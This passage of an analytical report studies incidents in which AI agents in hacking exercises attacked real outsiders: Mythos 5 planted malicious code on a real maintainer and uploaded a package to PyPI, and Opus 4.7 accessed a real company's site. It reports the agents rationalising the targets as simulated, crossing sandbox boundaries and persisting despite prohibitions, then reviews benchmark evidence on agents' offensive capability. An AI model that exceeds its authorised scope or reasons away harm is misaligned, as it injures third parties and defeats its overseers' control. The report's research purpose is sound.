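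The prompt did not forbid agents from acting against outsiders over the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the challenge's intended scope to solve it. But AISI notes that this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also acted this way in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

Järviniemi and colleagues investigated why Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated. They reconstructed the situation just before it submitted the malicious code, then asked Mythos 5 and several other models whether the maintainer was real. From the answers, they compiled 15 types of justification that they considered clearly invalid, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. At least seven of them resemble reasoning that works on practice machines.

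| Justification | Share of answers | Related convention | Why it is invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project contains a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant | 90% | Planted clues | Many human developers use such assistants |
| The maintainer's profile mentions AI coding tools | 83% | Planted clues | Human developers often mention them |
| The profile or project page invites contributions | 49% | Planted clues | Open-source developers commonly do this |
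| The exercise must be solvable | 34% | Solvability guarantee | It assumes that this route is part of the exercise |
| Other routes look blocked | 26% | Single intended path | It makes the same assumption |
| The project matches the exercise's theme words | 21% | Helpful names | The agent had found the project by searching for such words |
| A real CTF would never authorise an attack on an outsider | 17% | Single intended path | It assumes that this route is part of the exercise |

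The percentages are almost certainly Mythos 5's, because the excerpts all come from Mythos 5 and the list omits the one justification that Mythos 5 never used. The catalogue does not name the model beside each figure. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 often used the justifications in similar proportions, though their overall rates differed.

The justifications about the project's contents treat ordinary details as signs of a challenge author. In one answer, Mythos 5 described a set of details, including the maintainer's invitation to contribute, as "challenge authorship, not coincidence". This would be a reasonable guess on a practice machine, where most odd details are deliberate. The argument from theme words is weak for a different reason. An agent that searches a huge public site for words related to its exercise will find matches even among unrelated projects.

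Järviniemi and colleagues describe the arguments from solvability, blocked routes and a real CTF's rules as circular. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The exercise must have a designed way in.
2. The only way in that the agent has found goes through this maintainer.
3. The exercise's designers must therefore control the maintainer.

The conclusion follows only if the designed route goes through the maintainer, which is what the agent needs to prove. In the earlier example of a practice machine with ten services, the guarantee covers only those ten, so the agent can't extend it to a service on a stranger's computer. If all ten seem secure, either the agent missed something or the exercise is broken.

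Responsible CTF designers do not authorise attacks on outsiders, which is a good reason to conclude that a route through an outsider is unintended. From the same premise, Mythos 5 concluded that the person could not be an outsider. It reasoned in much the same way in the PyPI incident, where it could have treated "surely not the intended solution" as a reason to stop.

These percentages come from Mythos 5's answers to a direct question, so they show how it defended its plan, which may not be why it adopted the plan. A preliminary look at the reasoning it wrote before answering found similar mistakes, but it wrote that reasoning in response to the same question.

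### Operational failure or motivated reasoning?

In its July post, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In an alignment failure, the model's own tendencies differ from what its developers want. Anthropic argued that the models had been instructed to attack and told there was no internet, and that they "arguably reasonably" believed the systems they found were simulated. Practice networks often contain realistic details, so a realistic target does not prove that an agent has left the exercise. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it realised its target was real.

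Anthropic's position changed within weeks. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, blames poor operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In September, Anthropic said it should not have relied on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. The research model's decision to stop also came to look lucky, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed away within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

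Järviniemi and colleagues also argue that Mythos 5 probably engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning that it favoured conclusions that let it continue its task. They point out that it gave more invalid justifications than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain the errors. They also note that the errors all supported continuing.

The fact that all the errors pointed the same way is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems. The maintainer was real, so the only possible wrong answer was "simulated". A model that had learned to expect simulations would make the same mistakes without any motive to finish the task. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding cases in which the maintainer is simulated and calling the maintainer real would let the agent continue. A model that reasons towards whatever suits its task should then mistakenly call the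 maintainer real.

Their evidence about behaviour is stronger. During a long run, the harness periodically has the model summarise its work and continue from the summary. Mythos 5's summary called the people it was targeting "personas". The researchers replaced such words with neutral ones and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the account was older than the exercise and that an attack would affect real people. They then let the model continue with simulated tools.

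When asked, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope if it had been given about four clarifications. But even with the full 16 clarifications, it continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. This result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

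Anthropic and AISI therefore now mostly agree on whether the models' reasoning was biased, and both accept that the test set-ups contributed. The role of the conventions is less clear.

### Whether the conventions caused the attacks

Anthropic tested whether beliefs about the exercise caused the attacks by editing the records of the incidents and letting the models continue from the edited versions, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with the summary. Removing a belief that caused an attack should stop the attack, whereas an agent that used the belief only as an excuse will carry on without it or find another excuse.

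| Agent | Change to the record | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was a real, long-established business | Acted on the company's site in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Fell to 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note in the user's instructions prohibiting access | Fell to 0% |
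| Mythos 5 (PyPI) | Stronger signs that the registry was real | Pursued the plan about as often as before, roughly 45% |
| Mythos 5 (PyPI) | A plain statement that the registry was on the public internet | Never uploaded by the original route; 22% looked for a simulated one |
| Mythos 5 (AISI) | 16 clarifications about the maintainer | Continued in all 25 runs |

A convention does seem to have been a cause for Opus 4.7. It usually accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. It also said in 75 per cent of its answers that it had authorisation, apparently because it could reach the site and the names matched, and it largely stopped when the record contradicted this. It had not considered who had given permission, and when Anthropic asked, it always conceded that nobody had.

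The results for Mythos 5 are harder to interpret. In the PyPI replays, the stronger signs raised the share of runs in which it said that the registry might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but hardly changed what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues also added clarifications that removed the basis for several of the justifications in their catalogue. In one, they told the agent that the match with the theme words was a coincidence, and in another that nothing in the practice networks used the project's software, so the attack could not lead to the flag. Mythos 5 continued anyway, so those beliefs were not necessary for the attack. However, it still had a flag to find and a prompt urging it not to give up, so the solvability guarantee could still have been a cause.

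The agent may have given more weight to what it had read most recently, which would explain why a plain statement stopped the PyPI upload while 16 clarifications did not stop the attack on the maintainer. Anthropic put its statement in the output that Mythos 5 had just received, whereas the clarifications were spread through a long summary.

Another possibility is that the agents trusted their prompts too much. Anthropic showed each output from the PyPI run to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, which judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1 per cent of them that way. Part of this gap could be reasonable, since the agent in the run had been told it was in a simulation.

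Suppose the prompt makes an agent 95 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, and each sign of reality is five times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The agent should then be 79 per cent sure after one sign and 13 per cent sure after three independent signs. A good replica could produce many convincing signs at once, so the agent's confidence might reasonably fall more slowly, but it should still fall.

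Mythos 5 expressed more confidence that its targets were simulated as evidence against this grew. Shortly after it committed to the PyPI plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88 per cent of its answers, but by the time it published the package it almost never did. Järviniemi and colleagues found the same trend in their replays. Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on, although a model that reviewed the evidence found that in 18 of 25 runs it pointed against a link to the exercise. Trust in the prompt could explain why the agents were wrong at first, but not why Mythos 5 became more certain.

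Anthropic also tested agents outside CTF challenges, on simulated programming and data tasks that they could not complete without crossing the boundary of their isolated environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 per cent of runs, and the later Mythos 5.1 in none. These tasks had no flags or planted clues, so Mythos 5's willingness to cross boundaries does not depend on CTF conventions. But leaving a test environment differs from attacking a stranger, and those conventions could still have influenced whom it attacked.

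Most plausibly, a convention led Opus 4.7 to attack a company it would otherwise have left alone. The conventions probably helped Mythos 5 choose a target and gave it reasons to continue, but a strong tendency to finish its task better explains why it kept going.

The solvability guarantee is the main convention that still needs testing. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model quit in every replay within four turns of losing its target. But this instruction both warned that the exercise might be broken and gave the agent permission to stop. Researchers could separate these effects by giving some agents only the warning, some only the permission, and others both or neither. They could also repeat the test with an ordinary work task instead of a flag. If the warning alone stopped most attacks, the guarantee would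 be an important cause, whereas pressure to finish would be the better explanation if only the permission mattered.

Training may also have taught the models to assume that their surroundings are simulated. In one part of Mythos 5's training, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts in about 0.025 per cent of episodes on the grounds that a website or application was simulated. It was right about the simulation in those episodes, and Anthropic suspects that such training inclines models to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure. The company also developed impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, but did not use them to train the final version of Mythos 5. A version trained with a broader set of alignment tasks scored about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The set was varied, so the improvement can't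 be credited to the impossible tasks alone.

All of this evidence rests on a handful of real incidents, and the replays have weaknesses too. They usually start after the agent has already begun to misbehave, which may make it more likely to continue. In fully simulated versions, an agent that calls its surroundings fake is correct. In one such test, which Anthropic ran 150 times, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, but in every one of those it had described at least part of the environment as fake. This kind of test can't show whether it would also have treated the real internet as fake.

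Researchers also have to rely heavily on what the models say. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of its answers normally, and in 27 per cent when Anthropic told it the operators would not read them. Anthropic also examined the models' internal activity and found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not express, but considers these results inconclusive.

### Stating what is in scope

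In July, Anthropic suggested that the agents would probably not have gone onto the internet if the prompts had clearly stated which systems were in and out of scope. A scope statement corrects the assumption that every reachable system is a target, so it should work best on an agent that really makes that assumption. The results for Opus 4.7 fit this explanation, since a prohibition in its instructions stopped every attack.

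The effect of a reminder wore off quickly with Mythos 5. Anthropic replayed its run with a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The agent stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. It never stopped without one. The incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a one-sentence reminder at the start of a run might have little influence by the time the agent gets stuck.

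Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated challenges with a specified target. In two that they published in full, the prompt lists the addresses in scope and a few out of scope. Each challenge began with a summary of long, unsuccessful efforts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent and Opus 5 in 1 per cent. The researchers did not run the same challenges without the scope information, so how many attacks that information prevented is unknown.

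The agents' reasons for holding back suggest that some models' restraint is more reliable than others'. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account, so it might have gone ahead if those obstacles had been smaller. GPT-6 Astra's results are hard to interpret because it wrote in 89 per cent of runs that its tool outputs were fabricated. Opus 5.5 made no delivery attempts, but the newer Claude models suspected more often that the researchers were testing their alignment, which may have made them more cautious.

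A scope statement that lists forbidden systems can suggest that everything else is allowed. Mythos 5 occasionally argued that the maintainer must be a legitimate target because he or she was not on such a list. A statement that lists permitted systems and forbids everything else leaves less room for this argument. Testers should repeat the rule during long runs, particularly after the harness has summarised earlier work, and give the agent a working way to report a broken challenge. They also need to block access to outside systems, since even a clear prohibition did not always stop Mythos 5.

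A scope statement can also make a challenge easier. An agent that knows the flag is on one of three named networks can ignore everything else, which narrows its search much as removing rabbit holes would. This help is realistic if the score is meant to predict how well an agent would do a professional penetration tester's job, since testers also work within an agreed scope. A score meant to measure the threat from criminals could be slightly too high, because they have no such list of networks.

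## How far results on practice targets carry over to live networks

The argument that practice targets flatter agents has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Practice targets follow design conventions, such as a flag, a clean path and a guaranteed solution.
2. Agents succeed more often because of these conventions.
3. Live networks lack them.
4. Scores on practice targets therefore overstate how well agents would do in live networks.

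The first premise is well documented, at least for Hack The Box, which puts its rules in writing and checks new machines against them.

The second is supported by measurements for only some conventions. Audits have found agents submitting flags without carrying out an attack, and one agent's success rate nearly doubled when it could search the web for published solutions. Nobody appears to have run a comparable test for machine names or for the guarantee that a machine can be solved.

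The third premise has the least evidence. Companies do not plant flags, and almost no company network has a public walkthrough. But nobody seems to have counted how often live servers have revealing names, or how many dead ends intruders meet on live networks.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because a live network may be easier than a practice machine in other ways. A hard Hack The Box machine may have one narrow way in, whereas a company may have left a default password on a server. Only tests of the same agents on both kinds of target can show which effect is larger, and few such tests exist.

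### Hints and harmless services on simulated hosts

Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shell or Nothing*, tested agents on AutoPenBench's 33 CTF-style tasks and on 230 hosts from TermiBench, a benchmark they built to resemble ordinary servers more closely. Each TermiBench host runs one service with a publicly known vulnerability and up to seven harmless services chosen from the most common on the internet. The agent starts with only a range of network addresses and succeeds when it gets a command prompt on the host. Agents had five attempts at each target and needed to succeed only once.

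The hosts are simulated and nobody defends them, so this is not a test on live networks, but it is useful because it removes design conventions in stages. The table shows results for VulnBot, an agent designed for CTF challenges, running on the model DeepSeek-V3.

| Targets | Hints in the instructions | Harmless services per host | VulnBot's successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPenBench | Yes | None | 9 of 33 (27%) |
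| AutoPenBench | No | None | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| TermiBench | No | None | 2 of 30 (7%) |
| TermiBench | No | 1 to 7 | 13 of 200 (6.5%) |

Most of the fall came when the researchers removed the hints, such as where to start and which route to take. The tasks stayed the same, so this is one of the few direct measurements of the second premise. The harmless services seem to have made little difference, but VulnBot was already failing on more than 90 per cent of the single-service hosts, which left little room for a further fall.

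TermiAgent, Mai and colleagues' own agent, did better on the simulated hosts than on the CTF tasks. With DeepSeek-V3, it took over 128 of the 230 hosts (56 per cent) and solved 15 of the 33 tasks (45 per cent). Its library of more than 2,400 exploits for known vulnerabilities is useful against the hosts, which all have such a vulnerability, but is little help with a cryptography puzzle. With another model, Qwen3-30B, it took over 118 hosts, but only 83 when the researchers removed the exploits they had collected from public code repositories.

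Adding harmless services had no consistent effect on TermiAgent's success rate. When the number of services per host rose from one to eight, the rate fell from 57 to 48 per cent with DeepSeek-V3 but rose from 40 to 72 per cent with Qwen3-30B. Both models faced the same hosts, so the number of services was probably not the main obstacle.

VulnBot's CTF score therefore overstated its performance on these hosts, while TermiAgent's score slightly understated its own. Both the size and direction of the error depended on whether the agent's tools suited the new targets.

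### Clean tests and messy networks

Happe and Cito describe several features of real networks that CTF tasks and simulated hosts usually don't reproduce. For example, exploits can fail by chance. EternalBlue, the Windows exploit that breaks Hack The Box's machine Blue, is unlikely to work on any one try and sometimes crashes the target.

A crash sets an attacker back much more on a live server than in a test. Suppose an exploit works on 50 per cent of tries, crashes the server on 20 per cent and does nothing on the other 30 per cent. If testers restart the machine after every crash, an agent that keeps trying will eventually get in. If the first crash ends the attack, the agent's chance of success is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2), or about 71 per cent. The crashed server may also have been the only route to the next server, and its owner now has a reason to investigate.

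Real networks may also have active defenders, which TermiBench lacked, like every testbed in Happe and Cito's survey.

Background activity can make a live network harder or easier to attack than an idle practice machine. Employees log in, scheduled jobs run, and some attacks depend on catching one of these events at the right time. An agent that has only attacked idle machines may not know to wait. But this activity also gives intruders opportunities that idle machines lack, such as logins to intercept.

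Happe and Cito finally contrast security researchers with penetration testers. Many CTF challenges reward reverse engineering, which penetration testers need less than security researchers do. Penetration testers also leave forensics, another common CTF category, to specialists. Clients often ask penetration testers to assume that an intruder is already inside the network. The tester then starts from an ordinary position on the network and combines several minor weaknesses on different machines, which a challenge with only one computer cannot include.

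Happe and Cito argue from the literature and from practice, and do not measure how much each of these features would lower an agent's success rate. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind PentestGPT, offers some evidence on long attack chains. It examines 200 failed runs by five agents. On XBOW's web challenges, which usually take one to three steps, better tools would have resolved 68 per cent of the failures. On GOAD, a practice copy of a company's Windows network where attacks take five to ten steps, 79 per cent of the failures would have persisted even with better tools. The agents there forgot passwords they had found, committed too early to one route or kept exploring without attacking. A benchmark of short challenges is therefore a poor test for the failures that matter most in a network.

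### Professionals and agents on a university network

The most direct evidence comes from Lin and colleagues' comparison of agents with ten professionals on a live university network. Seven of the network's 12 sections were open to the internet, and the others required a private connection. The researchers neither added nor removed vulnerabilities beforehand. People and agents worked from the same kind of virtual machine, and most of the agents received the same instructions.

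The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, uses a supervising model to assign work to helper agents, several of which can run at once. A separate component tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS reports it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted, to match the time the professionals had. Every valid finding earned points for its technical difficulty and severity. The scoring gave difficult attacks more weight than an ordinary penetration test would, since clients usually want to hear about easy ways in first.

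| Tester | Score on the university network | Score on Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 111.4 | Not tested |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 95.2 | Not tested |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 53.2 | 48.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 38.6 | Not tested |
| Weakest professional | 25.4 | Not tested |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 | 35% |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 19.4 | 45.9% |

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS came second overall, and the GPT-5 version beat half of the professionals. Three other agents found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it got stuck while exploring the network.

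ARTEMIS had an advantage partly because it kept working. Codex declared itself finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, although both could have continued. An agent can stop working on a CTF challenge once it has the flag, but if it stops after its first few findings on a network with about 8,000 hosts, it leaves most of the targets unexamined.

Lin and colleagues then tested whether a lack of skill explained why ARTEMIS had missed vulnerabilities that professionals had found. They chose four of these and gave the GPT-5 version two hours at each of five levels of help, from detailed hints down to just the name of the host. It found all four at least once. One was a mail server that let anyone send forged messages, which it found at all three levels with specific hints but at neither of the other two. It found another, a database flaw, only with the most detailed hints.

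This suggests that ARTEMIS could carry out the attacks but often did not notice where to use them. Each combination had only one run, though, and luck clearly played a part. ARTEMIS found an unprotected remote-control page when told only which host to examine, but missed it when given the most detailed hints.

Some differences between people and agents had nothing to do with conventions. Eight of the ten professionals took over a Windows machine through that remote-control page, which requires a mouse and a screen, and ARTEMIS struggled to operate it. Modern browsers would not open the login page of an older Dell management server, so none of the professionals got in, but ARTEMIS did from the command line.

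The study ran each agent once, on one network, with models from 2025, which is a small basis for general claims. The university had also relaxed its defences for the test, which lasted ten hours, while a typical penetration test lasts one to two weeks.

### Counting findings instead of flags

*From Controlled to the Wild* keeps practice targets but replaces the flag with a list of each target's known vulnerabilities, which security researchers compile beforehand. Five of its six authors work for the vendor Ethiack, which calls the method EthiBench. The agent receives a web address and an instruction to find and exploit everything it can. A language model compares each reported finding with every entry on the list, and a matching algorithm ensures that each vulnerability counts only once. People periodically review the unmatched findings and add any real ones to the list. On 50 findings that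 experts had already judged, the model chosen for this comparison made about one mistake on average.

One of the three targets, xben-090, is a challenge from XBOW's benchmark. Under flag-based scoring, an agent gets one point or none. The researchers listed 20 vulnerabilities in the challenge, so an agent that captures the flag may have missed most of what a client would want to know.

EthiBench reports precision, the share of an agent's findings that are real, and recall, the share of known vulnerabilities that it finds. A common summary of the two, the F1 score, is their harmonic mean:

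F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, one agent reports 50 findings on targets with 108 known vulnerabilities, and 40 are real. Its precision is 80 per cent, its recall 37 per cent and its F1 score 0.51. A more cautious agent reports 21 findings, and 20 are real. Its precision is 95 per cent, but its recall is only 19 per cent and its F1 score 0.31. If both captured the flag, they would score the same on a CTF benchmark.

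The measured results show the same trade-off. Claude Code had the highest F1 score, and 81 per cent of its findings were real. Strix, an open-source agent running on the same model, was about 14 percentage points more precise but found far fewer of the vulnerabilities. Combining the findings of three Strix runs nearly doubled its recall. No agent found every vulnerability in a single run on any target, and the agents' ranking changed from target to target.

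The paper does not include Ethiack's own agent, Hackian, which ranked first when Ethiack added it in a later blog post. Ethiack acknowledges that readers should distrust a company that wins on its own benchmark, and has published the method and the lists so that others can check.

All three EthiBench targets are deliberately insecure applications, and the agents know there is something to find, so EthiBench does not measure how well results carry over to live networks. It does show that, even on these targets, scoring by flags rather than findings can change which agent looks best.

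### Whether rankings agree

A buyer or regulator may care less about an agent's exact score than about which of two agents is better. The available comparisons have mixed results.

| Comparison | On practice targets | On larger or live targets | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS and CyAgent, both on GPT-5 (Lin and colleagues) | 48.6% and 45.9% on Cybench | 53.2 and 19.4 points, live | Yes, but a near tie became a wide gap |
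| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both in CyAgent (Lin and colleagues) | 45.9% and 35% on Cybench | 19.4 and 23.6 points, live | No |
| VulnBot and Cochise, both on GPT-5 (Deng and colleagues) | 8 and 4 of 13 boxes | 1 and 2 of 5 hosts on GOAD | No |
| TermiAgent and VulnBot, both on DeepSeek-V3 (Mai and colleagues) | 15 and 9 of 33 tasks | 128 and 15 of 230 simulated hosts | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, both in TermiAgent (Mai and colleagues) | 15 and 10 of 33 tasks | 128 and 131 of 230 simulated hosts | No, though the hosts are nearly a tie |

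The two Cybench scores for GPT-5 are consistent with 18 and 17 successes out of 37 tasks, a difference of one task. Lin and colleagues attribute that gap to chance, and think ARTEMIS helps a model plan and organise long tasks without adding to its knowledge of security. That kind of help would barely raise scores on a benchmark of short, separate challenges.

Cochise, which Happe and Cito built for company Windows networks, is specialised in the opposite direction. Deng and colleagues tested it with four models, and with each one it ranked last or joint last on the 13 Hack The Box and VulnHub machines but first on GOAD. It led on GOAD by only one or two hosts, but chance is an unlikely explanation because it led with all four models.

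Only the two comparisons from the university involve a live network, and each uses one live run per agent. The reversal between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in particular could easily disappear in a second run. The comparisons suggest that a large lead on practice targets may carry over to a live network when both agents suit the new targets, but that a small lead is almost no help in predicting which agent will do better there.

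### Weak passwords and old software

The strongest reason to expect practice skills to carry over is that many live systems have the same weaknesses as easy practice machines. The university scanned for vulnerabilities every month and had strict rules on updates, yet six of the ten professionals got into Dell management servers with the manufacturer's default password. Both critical vulnerabilities that the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS found were also default passwords on such servers. Players also use a default password to break into Jerry, a beginner machine on Hack The Box.

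*PentestAgent* (2024) justifies testing on known vulnerabilities by arguing that many organisations are slow to install updates. It also uses vulnerabilities that a public scoring system rates as likely to be exploited, which brings the test closer to what intruders use.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) conclude that unskilled novices can probably exploit many unpatched systems now or will be able to very soon. In an earlier study by their employer, the research organisation RAND, people using chatbots from August 2025 almost never solved the harder CTF challenges, even with eight hours. In April 2026, Claude Code solved every challenge in the set in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge.

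Sperisen and colleagues tested CTF challenges, not unpatched company systems, so this conclusion depends on how similar the two are. TermiBench makes it more plausible. Its 230 simulated hosts all ran software with a known vulnerability, and TermiAgent took over 137 of them using a model small enough to run on a laptop. Neither result shows what would happen if someone were watching the network. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders and note that AI may strengthen defenders too, which a test of attack alone doesn't measure.

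Human testers use CTF techniques in their work, which also supports some carry-over, but this is weaker evidence for agents. A person who has learned an attack on a practice machine usually knows why it works, whereas an agent may have solved the machine by following a remembered walkthrough.

Agents also entered real organisations' systems without permission in the incidents disclosed in July 2026. These incidents show that practice-style attacks can work on live systems, but they do not provide a success rate because the agents were not given a fixed list of organisations to attack.

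Practice scores can understate what an agent could do, because a live network often offers more ways in. The professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities at the university, most of which only one or two of them noticed. Suppose an agent has a 10 per cent chance of finding and exploiting any given way in. On practice machines with one way in each, it would score 10 per cent. On a network with 20 independent ways in, its chance of exploiting at least one would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Real weaknesses are less independent, and many don't give access to anything valuable, but an agent with a poor score could still be dangerous to a neglected network.

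### What a score can support

People use practice scores to claim that an agent has mastered a technique, that it is better than another agent, or that it could break into a particular organisation. The evidence differs greatly from one claim to another.

A success on a practice target is good evidence that the agent can carry out the techniques it used, provided the record shows a real attack. Lovelace and colleagues' doubt about remembered walkthroughs matters less here, because an agent working from memory still has to carry out the attack. But a success shows only that the agent can execute a technique, and it may not use that technique on a live network unless someone points it to the right place. On the university network, ARTEMIS could carry out attacks that it had failed to think of by itself.

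A failure is much weaker evidence that the agent lacks a dangerous technique, because the cause may be the software or instructions around the model. In Mai and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 solved 22 of AutoPenBench's 33 tasks in the benchmark's own harness but only three in VulnBot, which could not process the long, complex commands that GPT-5 wrote. The researchers suspect that published solutions helped with the 22, so the harness may not account for the whole gap. Deng and colleagues raised PentestGPT's success rate on XBOW's challenges from 27 to 38 per cent by giving it better instructions for its tools.

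Ranking agents by their practice scores is reasonable only when the gap between their scores is large and the intended work resembles the test. The best agent for single websites, for example, may not be the best for a company's network. Ranking becomes impossible once every agent solves every challenge, and Sperisen and colleagues think CTFs may be close to that point.

Almost no evidence supports using scores on practice targets to predict success against an organisation's network. ARTEMIS and CyAgent, running the same model, scored nearly the same on Cybench, but on the university's network ARTEMIS found two critical vulnerabilities and CyAgent found none.

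Deng and colleagues make such a prediction from a much better practice result. Their new agent, PentestGPT v2, entered a Hack The Box season in 2025, when the machines were new and had no public walkthroughs. It solved 10 of 13, including all eight easy and medium ones, and ranked in the top 100 of 8,036 active participants. They take its perfect record on the easier machines as a sign that it is ready for typical company targets. The new machines ruled out help from walkthroughs, but each still had a flag, a planned route and a guaranteed solution, and none had a defender. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers say they treat benchmark results as measures of specific technical skills, not predictions of real-world effectiveness, which is the safer reading.

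Researchers would have to test the same agents on many live networks to turn practice scores into predictions. If agents broke into about half of them, researchers would need roughly 96 independently chosen organisations to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. Testing thousands of hosts at one university cannot replace this, because those hosts share administrators and policies. A bank that wants to know whether an agent could reach its payment server would learn more from an authorised test on its own network, with its usual defences on and its security staff free to respond.
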